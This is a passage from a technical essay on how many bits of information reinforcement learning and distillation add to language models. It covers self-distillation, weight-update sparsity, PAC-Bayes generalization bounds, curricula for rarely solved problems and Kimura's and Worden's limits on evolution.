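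Self-distillation also shows how an algorithm can discard information. If the critiques are so good that every revised answer passes, a baseline equal to their average reward makes every multiplier zero, and the model learns nothing from the correct solutions. Song and colleagues used the average reward of the first attempts instead, so the signal disappears only once the first attempts are all correct.

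Programs can produce feedback without a critic. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, start from messages such as a runtime error, with the line where it occurred and the input that caused it. The model first writes a program. The same model then reads the message and recalculates the probability of each token it had written. The multiplier on a token is

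log [ p(token | question, message) / p(token | question) ]

In one example, a user wants a function that returns the numbers up to n, and the model's program includes n. The model then recalculates the probabilities of its code given the feedback "Don't include n". They fall for the part that sets the end of the range and hardly change elsewhere. The correction takes little compute because the model rereads its attempt instead of writing a new one.

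On 131 contest programming problems, this method raised the score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and tested on the same problems, keeping some of the unit tests hidden during training, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on new problems. To test whether the gain came from the richer message or the separate multipliers, they averaged the multipliers over each attempt, leaving one number per attempt as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The score fell but stayed above the score from training on verdicts alone, so the message helped even without any information about which tokens were at fault.

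Written feedback helps most when a pass/fail verdict carries the least information. On problems that the base model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, a failed attempt carries less than a thousandth of a bit, while an error message still carries many bits. On these problems, updating the model after each message gave the same chance of finding a solution as repeated sampling, with a third of the attempts.

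But extra bits of outside feedback can't explain all of the improvement. Hübotter and colleagues also tested tasks that return only pass or fail, where the model reread its failed attempts next to one of its successful attempts at the same question. It averaged 70.2%, against 66.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods received at most one bit of feedback per attempt, so the difference must come from how they used it.

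A model must also understand the feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a model acting as its own teacher relies on its existing ability to interpret what it reads. Consistent with this, Hübotter and colleagues found that their method's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning was largest in bigger models, and that it did worse on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights.

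### A teacher's score for every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt and a teacher model scores each token. The reward on token yₜ is log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ), which is negative when the teacher finds the token less likely than the student did. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The correct answer is zero, because the ice melts, but a small Qwen model treated the question as arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the words that began its wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before.

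On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The Qwen team reported 67.6% on the 2024 AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation from the same starting model. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the lab's replication as independent confirmation that the method is efficient.

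The lab says distillation is faster because a model learns a number of bits proportional to an episode's length, whereas with reinforcement learning it learns a fixed number per episode. To test this, the lab trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, the lab estimates that it reduced computation by a factor of 50 to 100, excluding the computation used to train the teacher.

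In this experiment, the teacher can't have contained more information about the scorer than its own rewards supplied. By the data-processing inequality, neither can the student, however many numbers it receives per episode. The 30,000 bits in the table are therefore the channel's capacity, and most of what passes through it here must be repetition or irrelevant to the scorer. The student learned faster because the teacher had already done the search. The lab similarly suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to look for good strategies, and that copying a strategy takes little computation once it has been found.

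The lab also ran distillation on a single calculus problem, for 20 steps of 256 attempts each. The student still came close to its teacher's score on the 2024 AIME. Right-or-wrong verdicts on those 5,120 attempts could have revealed only that problem's answer, so the teacher's scoring of the attempts must have conveyed something more general about how to work through problems.

The model learned facts it lacked through a different kind of training. To teach it to answer questions about the lab's internal documents, the lab used ordinary next-token training on those documents, mixed with chat data, which raised accuracy from 18% to 36%. This weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, but distillation from its earlier version restored most of that ability.

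Several researchers warn that a teacher's scores can mislead. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes that teacher and student may disagree strongly about a token only because their styles differ, so each update is noisier and more biased than one based on a verifiable outcome. The blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) discusses a paper that found the teacher's signal surprisingly brittle on long tasks. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it is still unclear when the signal helps and when it hurts.

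### Which bits concern the task

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord, argued in July 2026 that reinforcement learning supplies far fewer bits than pretraining, but that its bits are about what the developer wants. A reward depends only on whether the task succeeds, while the pretraining loss covers every next token. Most of those tokens have little bearing on success, so most of the bits in pretraining are noise for that purpose. Patel's essay *bits per sample* describes the same noise. Even a very good model gets an update when the next word depends on one person's arbitrary answer to a question, and such updates drown out those from the few tokens that the model could learn to predict.

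Millidge compares reinforcement learning to lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which reduces noise and quickly improves a model. Pretraining spreads that improvement over a huge variety of small tasks, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on one. He thinks this explains why the gains from reinforcement learning are fast but don't spread far beyond the trained task.

He cites no evidence for several of the observations he sets out to explain, including that reinforcement learning is vastly more sample-efficient than pretraining and that it beats repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts. He takes the second as evidence against counting bits, because fine-tuning computes a loss on every token and should therefore win easily. But a correct count doesn't predict that fine-tuning will win, because the model wrote those attempts itself and the only outside information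 in them is that they passed. Song and colleagues point out that such fine-tuning amounts to policy-gradient training with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, so failed attempts contribute nothing. Fine-tuning of this kind should do no better than reinforcement learning, and in their experiments it did worse than methods with a baseline.

Millidge's main point still holds despite this objection, but his description of the reward bit as "all signal" needs qualifying. He assumes a perfectly specified reward and admits that the signal may vary a lot from one attempt to the next. The bit records only whether the attempt passed the task, but the update applies it to every token, relevant or not. Song and colleagues show, in a simplified setting, that reliably estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/p attempts at pass rate p, or about 100 attempts when the pass rate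 is 1% and a million when it is one in a million.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the relevant part can stand out from the rest, as in the following example. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a problem and 16 pass, so each pass gets a multiplier of +0.5 and each fail −0.5. The model checks its answer in 12 of the passing attempts and 4 of the failing ones, so checking gets a net push of 12 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 4. It opens with "Okay" in 8 of each, so that habit gets a net push of zero. An irrelevant habit may get a push by chance in any one batch, but such pushes cancel over many problems. Supervised fine-tuning on another writer's solutions has no such comparison, so if the writer always begins with "Okay", the update has to store that habit too.

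Gernitis tested whether denser feedback needs a larger add-on, as it should if the number of bits determined how large an update has to be. He trained the same model with three kinds of reward: a final verdict, a score for each step, and a teacher's score for each token. With each, he compared LoRA at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds, for 54 runs in total. Rank 1 matched full fine-tuning under all three rewards. With final verdicts, rank 1 scored 55.0% and full fine-tuning 55.3%. With a teacher, they scored 42.7% and 42.0%. He concludes that the information in the reward doesn't determine the size of the add-on.

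The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. Gernitis notes that it used one small model, one subject, and a test set of 100 problems, which makes each score uncertain by about five points. Each run was also short, with 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, so at one bit per token even the teacher could have supplied at most about 2.5 million bits. A rank-1 add-on for a model of this size has roughly a million parameters and, at two bits each, could hold about two million bits. The theory he was testing therefore barely predicts a need for a higher rank. Testing it would take a run that supplies clearly more information than the smallest add-on can hold, as the larger datasets did in Thinking Machines' supervised experiments.

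His results show that feedback with more bits does not always produce more learning. The teacher's scores were the densest feedback but raised accuracy by about 5 points, while final verdicts raised it by about 14. The teacher was a larger model whose answers averaged about 3,200 tokens, twice the student's limit. Its scores rewarded answers that resembled its own, whether or not they were correct. In Thinking Machines Lab's comparison, the teacher started from the same base model as the student and had already learned the task.

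## What the size of a weight update shows and what it does not

Gernitis varied the size of the add-on to find out how much information a training run adds to the weights. Researchers can also measure the update itself, and for models of about the same size the published figures range from 26 bytes to more than a hundred megabytes. Each figure is an upper bound on the information added, since a shorter description of the update may exist. A small figure therefore limits what training could have added, but a large one may only mean that nobody has found a shorter description.

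### Why most weights look the same after a training step

Engineers compress weight updates to send them between computers faster. A reinforcement-learning run often trains the model on one set of computers and generates attempts on another, and the second set needs the new weights every step or every few steps. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is slow to send over an ordinary connection.

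Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on MATH and compared their weights before and after each step. In BF16, the 16-bit number format the models run in, about 99% of the weights were unchanged after one step and more than 98% after eight. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that 99.3% to 99.4% of the weights were unchanged in five reinforcement-learning set-ups with a 30-billion-weight model, and about 98% or more in models with 8 to 671 billion weights.

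Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at every step of reinforcement learning. Nearly every weight moves, but rounding hides most of the movement, so reinforcement learning appears to change only 1% of the network.

BF16 can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them has to move about 0.00003 before it rounds to the next. Adam, the standard algorithm for applying gradients, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the size of its gradient. The learning rate in these runs was 0.000003, so a weight near 0.01 needs about ten steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes. The training computers keep a second copy of the weights at 32 bits, where these small moves add up.

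The spacing between BF16 values grows with the size of the number, so a larger weight has to change by more before its stored value changes. At this learning rate, a single step usually changes the stored value only for weights smaller than about 0.0008 in magnitude, and 95% to 98% of the weights in the five models are larger than that. A higher learning rate would make more changes visible, but Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable.

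Hu and colleagues measured how the share of changed weights depends on the number format in one run of their 30-billion-weight model.

| Number format | Weights that change between updates |
|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer spacing than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

The same training appears to have changed almost everything or almost nothing, depending on the row. The visible changes are spread across the network, with at least one changed value in about 94% of the weight matrices. They also accumulate, and Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which 5% to 30% of the weights differed between checkpoints that were further apart.

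### Sending one step's update without loss

Both teams send only the changed weights, using 2 bytes for each new value and 4 bytes for its position. If a fraction ρ of the weights has changed, the full model is 2/(6ρ) = 1/(3ρ) times the size of the update, or about 54 times at ρ = 0.62%.

Hu and colleagues then shorten the message further. They store the gap between each changed position and the next, which usually fits in 2 bytes, and compress the values to 60% to 70% of their original size. Each changed weight then takes about 3.2 bytes, and the update is 101 times smaller than the model. Across their four models, the reduction ranges from 60 to 101 times. They calculated these figures from the measured share of changed weights, assuming that the values compress to 60%, the favourable end of the range. Their timing tests used the uncompressed messages.

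The message is lossless, so the receiving computers end up with exactly the weights a full copy would have given them. Hu and colleagues checked this bit by bit at every transfer in a 500-step run, and the average reward was 0.738 with either method.

The size of a lossless update still depends on choices unrelated to what the model learns. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, one general-purpose compressor made the update 56 times smaller and another made it 79 times smaller. When they trained 7-billion-weight models over the public internet, they cut the learning rate to a third, and the reduction rose to about 130 times. There is no sign that these updates are near their minimum size. Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth transfer, about three quarters of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier one, and they suggest that a better code could use this repetition.

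### A million bits sent for every bit of reward

Miahi and Belilovsky's runs show how much larger a lossless update can be than the information in the rewards. Each step used 32 problems with 16 attempts each, for 512 episodes. At one bit per episode, a step's rewards carry at most 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The 7-billion-weight model takes up 14 gigabytes, so an update 79 times smaller is about 177 megabytes, or 1.4 billion bits. That is about 2.8 million times the 512-bit maximum.

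The one-bit figure is slightly low here because the reward combined four parts: a correct answer, the right format, some reasoning, and no text after the answer. If each part is pass or fail, the score carries at most 4 bits. At 4 bits, the update is about 700,000 times as large as the rewards.

Some of the excess comes from the randomly sampled text of the attempts. But even if all 512 attempts had reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, and each token had carried the 0.3 bits assumed in the previous section's example, the text would take only about 39 kilobytes to record, and the update is about 4,500 times larger.

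Almost all of the 177 megabytes is therefore the result of a calculation. The training computers use the old weights, the problems, the attempts and the scores to work out how each weight should move and which weights cross a rounding boundary. Other computers with these inputs, plus the 32-bit weights and Adam's running averages, could repeat the calculation and would not need the message. The engineers send the result because repeating the calculation would cost more than the bandwidth.

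Over 400 steps, the rewards total about 26 kilobytes at one bit per episode, while the lossless updates total about 71 gigabytes, five times the size of the model. The model can't hold that much information, so the total size of the updates doesn't measure how much it learned from the run.

### Four recipes for one tuned model

At the other extreme, Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers on the GSM8K maths problems. These numbers hold 208 bits, about 1/430 of the 90,000 bits that the run's rewards could carry. The same tuned model can be written down in at least four ways.

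| Recipe | Approximate size | What else the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| All the new weights | 14 gigabytes | Nothing |
| An ordinary rank-2 add-on | 12 megabytes | The starting model |
| The list of rewards | 11 kilobytes | The starting model, problems, seeds and code, and time to repeat the run |
| The 13 numbers | 26 bytes | The starting model, and code to build the add-on from them |

(The second row doubles Thinking Machines' count for a rank-1 add-on on a model of similar size.)

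The update contains only 208 bits, so at least 99.8% of the rewards' capacity did not end up in the weights. Much of that capacity was probably never used, since four verdicts on a problem with a single correct answer carry at most about 2.3 bits, and later passes over the same problems provide less new information than the first. The rest was lost through averaging. Policy-gradient training uses many noisy verdicts to decide whether one of the 13 numbers should be slightly higher or lower, much as someone might measure a table a thousand times and record only the mean.

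The 208 bits leave out several things that the update needs or that went into finding it.

- **The singular vectors.** TinyLoRA, the method behind the 13 numbers, moves each matrix only along the strongest input and output directions that it already has. A program can compute these from the starting model, so they add nothing to the description once the model is available. But they come from pretraining, and the same 13 numbers would do something quite different in another model. Morris and colleagues note that add-ons built on these directions do better in practice than ordinary LoRA with a random start.
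- **The fixed random matrices.** These turn the 13 numbers into a pattern of changes for each weight matrix. A short seed is enough to regenerate them, and since nobody chose them with the answers in view, they carry no information about the task. If a researcher had tried a thousand seeds and kept the best, the choice would have added up to 10 bits.
- **The learning-rate sweep.** Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates at each update size and averaged over three random seeds, which implies 21 runs. The choice doesn't lengthen the recipe, because whatever it contributed is already in the final 13 numbers. But it raises the search cost from 90,000 attempts to about 1.9 million.
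- **The code.** The shortest scripts of Vergara-Browne and colleagues took about 3,700 bits. A script that also builds the add-on would probably take more, so the whole recipe is at least about 20 times as long as the 13 numbers.

The 208-bit figure is still a valid measure of what training could have stored about GSM8K, given the starting model and the method. What it leaves out was either fixed before training or can be computed from the model. It does not measure the amount of information needed to solve school maths problems.

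Updates that produce similar gains also don't have to resemble each other. Hu and colleagues adopt an explanation from earlier research that ordinary reinforcement learning steers weight changes away from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrices. TinyLoRA can only change the weights along those directions, and it still raises maths scores. If both the explanation and this result are right, no single kind of update accompanies a gain in ability, so there is no one size to measure.

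### Where small updates fall short

Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math, the only one of the three models in their main comparison that isn't labelled as instruction-tuned. Its average score on six maths tests rose from 37.2 to 59.5 with full fine-tuning. Training only 196 parameters raised the average to 43.7, recovering about 29% of that gain, and the score on MATH fell slightly. Training 392 parameters recovered about 70%. The instruction-tuned model of the same size recovered 87% of its gain with 196 parameters.

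This is one comparison, and the two models differ in other ways, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier instruction tuning had already taught the model part of what it needed. The 26-byte update starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions and answer questions. A count starting from the base model would have to include the instruction tuning too.

Scores differ widely between model families even at a fixed size. With 100 trained parameters, the 3-billion-weight Llama model scored 60% on GSM8K and the Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%. Since both had the same number of trained parameters, the difference must come from the models.

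The number of bytes doesn't determine the result either. When Morris and colleagues kept the total size below a kilobyte, 32-bit numbers did better than 16-bit numbers, even after allowing for their double length. Scores also kept rising, at a slowing rate, until the update reached about 2 megabytes, almost 200 times as much as the rewards of the GSM8K run could carry. The extra room can't have been needed to store more rewards. It may have given training more useful directions to move in, or let the update store more information from the model's own work, which the reward total doesn't include.

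### What a small update guarantees

A short update does prove one thing, which the third section derived in a simple form: a model that differs from its starting point by only a few bits can't have memorised the answers to thousands of problems. Yuxuan Zhu, Rohan Alur and Daniel Kang turned this into a guarantee for realistic training runs in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, published in July 2026. With probability at least 1 − δ, every possible update satisfies

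R ≥ R̂ − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the maths model |
|---|---|---|
| R | Average reward on new problems from the same source | The unknown quantity |
| R̂ | Average reward on the training problems | Measured after training |
| Δ | Difference between the highest and lowest reward | 1 |
| m | Number of training problems | 456,285 |
| n | Answers sampled for each problem when measuring R̂ | 64 |
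| C | Length of the update in bits | 7,726 |
| δ | Probability that the guarantee fails | 0.05 |

This is a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The simple version in the third section gave each update an equal share of the permitted failure probability. This one gives an update of C bits a share of about 2 to the power −C, so shorter updates get larger shares. Researchers must fix the shares before looking at the training problems. The small term 2 ln C accounts for marking where an update's description ends, since the lengths differ.

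The factor 1 + 1/√n accounts for the random sampling of a language model's answers, which the simple version ignored. Because of this sampling, the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as if they were all drawn beforehand. The model adds a separate random number to its score for each possible next token and chooses the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a suitable distribution, this gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the update, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to it.

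For the maths model, C ln 2 is about 5,355, 2 ln C is 18, and the δ term is 4. (The δ term is ln(3/δ) because this version of the bound splits δ three ways.) The length of the update accounts for more than 99% of the sum. Dividing the sum by 2m = 912,570 and taking the square root gives 0.077, which the sampling factor (1 + 1/8) raises to 0.086. Zhu and colleagues scored only 4,096 randomly chosen training problems, because scoring all of them 64 times would have taken a lot of compute. This adds a penalty of 0.022, for a total of 0.109. With 95% confidence, the model's accuracy on new problems is at most about 11 points below its measured accuracy on the training problems.

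The penalty grows with the square root of the update's length, so larger updates quickly make the bound useless. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a summary of the work from the investment firm that sponsored it, gives an example with about 500,000 training problems, where a penalty of about 0.1 limits the update to a few kilobytes. Even a rank-1 LoRA for a 4-billion-weight model is more than 500 times too large, so its bound is vacuous.

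A failed guarantee is not evidence against a large update. The rank-1 model may do just as well on new problems, but the size of its update no longer guarantees that it will.

### Training with a large update and keeping a small one

The bound depends on the final update, not on how the developer found it. A developer can use as many trained parameters, attempts and learning rates as the search needs, provided that the final update is short. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom in their method, Progressive RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

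The first step is to train a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning with a rank-64 LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. On-policy distillation then transfers the teacher's behaviour to a fresh copy of Qwen3.5-4B that has only a TinyLoRA add-on. The add-on has 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. The last step is to round every number to one of five levels and compress the list of levels.

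For maths, the compressed list takes 7,642 bits. Storing the values of the five levels takes another 80 bits, and recording which of ten candidate numbers of levels was used takes 4 more. The singular vectors, the seed for the random matrices and the positions of the add-ons add no bits, because they were fixed before training began and are the same for every possible update. Anything chosen after seeing the data counts towards the total. The final updates for four subjects range from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for writing database queries, all under a kilobyte.

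The rounding has to be coarse, but finer than one bit per number. According to Bridgewater AIA Labs, every version of the method collapsed at one bit, while rounding too finely lengthened the update faster than it improved its accuracy.

The small models kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible. In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the starting model's measured accuracy and within 6 to 11 points of the small model's score. When reinforcement learning trained the small add-on directly, without distillation, the guarantees were about 15% lower on average.

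The first of these figures is the share of the teacher's accuracy, not of its improvement, that the small copy kept. If a starting model scored 50%, its teacher 80% and its small copy 70%, the copy would have kept 87.5% of the teacher's accuracy but only two thirds of its gain. In three of the four subjects, distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, so a noticeable part of the large update's effect may not fit into a kilobyte, at least with this method.

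Zhu and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems, and that nobody has shown that updates can stay this short for much larger models. The third section's caveat about pretraining data also applies. The maths problems come from a collection published in 2024 and Qwen3.5 dates from 2026, so the model may have seen some of them before.

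Developers who only want to certify a model can do so more easily by testing it on problems set aside before training. Zhu and colleagues' formula for this case has no term for the length of the update, and with 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, the penalty is about 2.4 points instead of 11. The formula that includes length matters to the debate about post-training because it links the size of an update to the kind of change the update makes.

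### New ability or old

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method gives the starting model "new capabilities that generalize beyond the training data". Morris and colleagues start from equally small updates and suggest almost the opposite, that the knowledge was already in the model and only its style had to change. The bound does not distinguish between these views because it compares the accuracy of the tuned and starting models on the same test, so any ability that the starting model has but does not show on that test counts as new.

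Two of the paper's results fit the second reading better. The largest gain was in database queries, where the starting model scored about 4% and the small model about 64%. A query counted only if it was inside particular tags, and training gave a penalty of −1 for answers that broke the format. A model that can write queries but ignores the tags scores nothing, so part of the gain may come from learning to use the tags.

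The other result comes from testing each small model outside its own subject. The model trained on maths did much better than the starting model on general-knowledge questions, including questions on medicine and law. Even its guaranteed accuracy was 25.9 points above the starting model's score. Maths problems can't have taught it medicine or law in an update of less than a kilobyte. It must have become better at using what it already knew, perhaps by reasoning more carefully or by marking its final answer in the format that both the maths and the general-knowledge scorers required.

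The evidence doesn't rule out that some of the gain is new in a stronger sense. If the model already has the parts, a habit of checking each step fits into a few bytes, but it may let the model solve problems that it would otherwise almost never solve. By Li and Liu's standard, such a habit could count as creation if the starting model could not have reached it within a reasonable budget. To find out how much of the gain is of this kind, one could prompt the starting model with a few worked examples in the required format, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, and measure the gap that remains.

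## How far repeated selection can carry a model from its starting point

Reinforcement learning changes the model after every batch, so each round selects from the attempts of a model that earlier rounds have already changed. People who think post-training only elicits abilities often say that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours the base model already has. That description would be fair if the model stayed the same while a developer sorted through its attempts.

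### One round of selection

Suppose a model makes many attempts at a problem. A developer keeps only the ones that pass, and trains the model until its attempts look like a random draw from those. If q(y) was the original probability of attempt y and p was the pass rate, the new probability is q(y)/p for every passing attempt and zero for the rest. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability) over the new distribution. Here the ratio is always 1/p, so the model has moved by

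log₂(1/p) bits

At a pass rate of p, the first success takes about 1/p attempts on average. Halving the pass rate adds one bit and doubles the average number of attempts. A pass rate of one in a thousand means about 10 bits and 1,000 attempts.

When the pass rate p is low, each verdict carries little information, but it takes more verdicts to reach a success, and the two effects nearly cancel. The verdicts up to and including the first success together carry about log₂(1/p) + 1.4 bits on average, slightly more than the move requires. The constraint is therefore the number of attempts needed to get a success, since the verdicts provide enough information once one occurs.

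### Ten steps with one chance in ten each

Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of getting each step of a ten-step solution right, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting the whole solution right is then 10⁻¹⁰, so selecting a correct solution takes log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits of information.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. If the scorer checks only the final answer, the model needs about 10 billion attempts on average to find one success. At 1,000 tokens each, those attempts total 10 trillion tokens, which is Ord's estimate of how much text OpenAI trained GPT-4 on. If the scorer instead checks each step as the model writes it, the model can retry a step until it passes and continue from there. This takes ten tries per step on average, or about 100 for the whole solution.

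| When the scorer gives a verdict | Average tries | Steps written | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step ten only | 10 billion, each of ten steps | 100 billion | 33 |
| After steps five and ten | 200,000, each of five steps | 1 million | 16.6 + 16.6 = 33 |
| After every step | 100, each of one step | 100 | 10 × 3.3 = 33 |

The searches in all three rows provide the same amount of information, but the first takes a billion times as much work as the last. Adding one checkpoint in the middle cuts the work by a factor of 100,000. So the number of bits in a solution doesn't determine whether a model can learn it. Similarly, in the guessing game in the first section, Ben needed either ten questions or about 512 to get ten bits.

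If the scorer can also judge each step when earlier steps are wrong, the model can work on all ten at once. It writes complete attempts, keeps the best version of each step, and has all ten right after about 28 attempts on average.

### How the next batch changes

Adding short problems to the training set can also break up the search, without a scorer that checks every step. Suppose the scorer judges only final answers, and each short problem needs one of the ten steps. The model passes these problems 10% of the time from the start, so it can begin training on them. If the improvement carries over, the pass rate on the ten-step problem rises too, even though the model has never solved it.

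| Success rate on each step | Pass rate on the ten-step problem | Average attempts to a first success | Bits still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 33 |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 170,000 | 17 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 35 | 5.1 |
| 90% | 35% | 3 | 1.5 |

By the fourth row, most batches of 64 attempts at the long problem include a rewarded one, so training can work on the problem directly. The tuned model finds a solution in one of every three attempts, though that solution had a negligible probability under the base model.

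The solution had some probability before training, but so does almost any text, as the first section noted. Describing training as selection therefore limits what it can teach only if the limit refers to a budget. A run with as many episodes as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, all spent on the ten-step problem with a verdict at the end, would have about one chance in 1,900 of producing even one success. The same budget spent first on short problems might be ample. Li and Liu include training in the budget that defines what a model can reach, so by their definition the solution may count as accessible from the start, even though no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would produce it.

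### Where the intermediate stages come from

Several groups have built such stages on purpose. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a model that failed a task on every attempt and still scored zero on the test set after training with baseline methods. When the researchers mixed in easier samples of the task, which the model could sometimes solve, ordinary pass-or-fail training taught it to solve the hard ones as well.

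Training can also be staged by changing the reward. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a warm-up that rewards the model for each test its program passes, even if the program fails others. After 100 training steps, the model earns a reward only if its program passes every test. The paper recommends this for problems that the starting model never solves, and reports that it also helps with problems the model rarely solves. On puzzles adapted from the game Manufactoria, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights improved faster and more steadily after the warm-up than when it trained on the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

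Whether a model needs partial credit depends on its starting ability. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a model to solve puzzles by generating video. Rewarding only complete solutions gave a usable signal on mazes, which the model could already solve fairly often. The same reward provided very little signal on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and FlowFree, a dot-joining game, because the model almost never solved them. Credit for getting parts of the puzzle right let the model learn before complete solutions became common.

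But giving partial credit requires knowing, or being able to check, what progress looks like. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether partial credit can lead a model to reasoning that its base model would almost never write. For maths, a judge model gives credit for any of five key parts of the correct solution. In a second task, the model has to produce a particular sequence, and the reward depends on the edit distance, the number of single-symbol changes needed to turn the output into the target. Both rewards require the scorer to have the answer. If the training succeeds, it will show that a model can learn a behaviour far outside its usual range, but the guidance will have come from the scorer.

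A scorer can't show a model how to solve a problem that nobody has solved. A proof checker can confirm that each line of an attempted proof is valid, but most valid lines don't bring the proof closer to completion, so passing the check is a weak sign of progress. Training on easier problems avoids this difficulty because scoring attempts at them requires only their answers. It helps with the hard problem only if what the model learns carries over, which is likely when the easier problems share steps with the hard one and doubtful when the hard one needs an idea that none of them uses.

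### What stops the process

The most obvious obstacle is a pass rate so low that no attempt in a batch succeeds, which leaves the weights unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, describes this happening to a 14-billion-weight model on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in software repositories. By step 146 the model's developers had made training stable and the attempts were still varied, but the average reward was about 0.18, compared with 0.20 at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test.

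That run gave partial credit, but it didn't help. The highest reward for any attempt was about 0.37, so attempts that passed a test can account for no more than about 0.02 of the average reward. The model earned nearly all its reward for something other than making tests pass, and it did not progress from that to fixing bugs. The training set was also small (about 280 bugs), and the final reward didn't indicate which of the roughly ten commands in an attempt had mattered.

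Selection can also remove a behaviour that a later stage needs. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on easy problems. A shortcut always works on them, while a general method works 60% of the time because the model still makes mistakes. If each round keeps only the passing attempts, the odds of using the general method are multiplied by 0.6 every round. After ten rounds the model uses it in 0.6% of attempts, and after twenty in about one in 27,000. If hard problems require the general method, the model will then almost never solve them, even though its pass rate on easy problems rose throughout training.

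A developer can guard against this by including harder problems from the start, as long as the general method sometimes solves them. Smaller updates also help because they limit the effect of a single lucky success.

### Bits per generation in natural selection

Evolution is the best-known example of repeated selection producing things that a single round of selection could never find. Biologists have argued for more than sixty years about how many bits of information evolution can accumulate, and their arguments resemble the debate about post-training.

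Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the genetic information in an organism as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. He argued that information builds up in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces an older one. He estimated the load at 0.199 in natural-logarithm units, or about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, this would give about 140 million bits over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, in line with his estimate on the order of 10⁸.

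Robert Worden derived a limit in 1995 and later defended it. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) measures the information in an organism's observable traits. A species with only blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. When each pair of parents has N offspring, Worden's limit on the long-term gain is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. This is the log₂(1/p) of the first example with p = 2/N, because on average two of the N offspring survive in a stable population. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same calculation in the essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where two survivors out of 16 children give 3 bits. He puts the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit.

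Ten generations of selection at 3 bits each give 30 bits, equivalent to picking one individual out of about a billion, even though no family had more than 16 children. This assumes that survivors pass on their advantages and that each new generation varies enough to select from.

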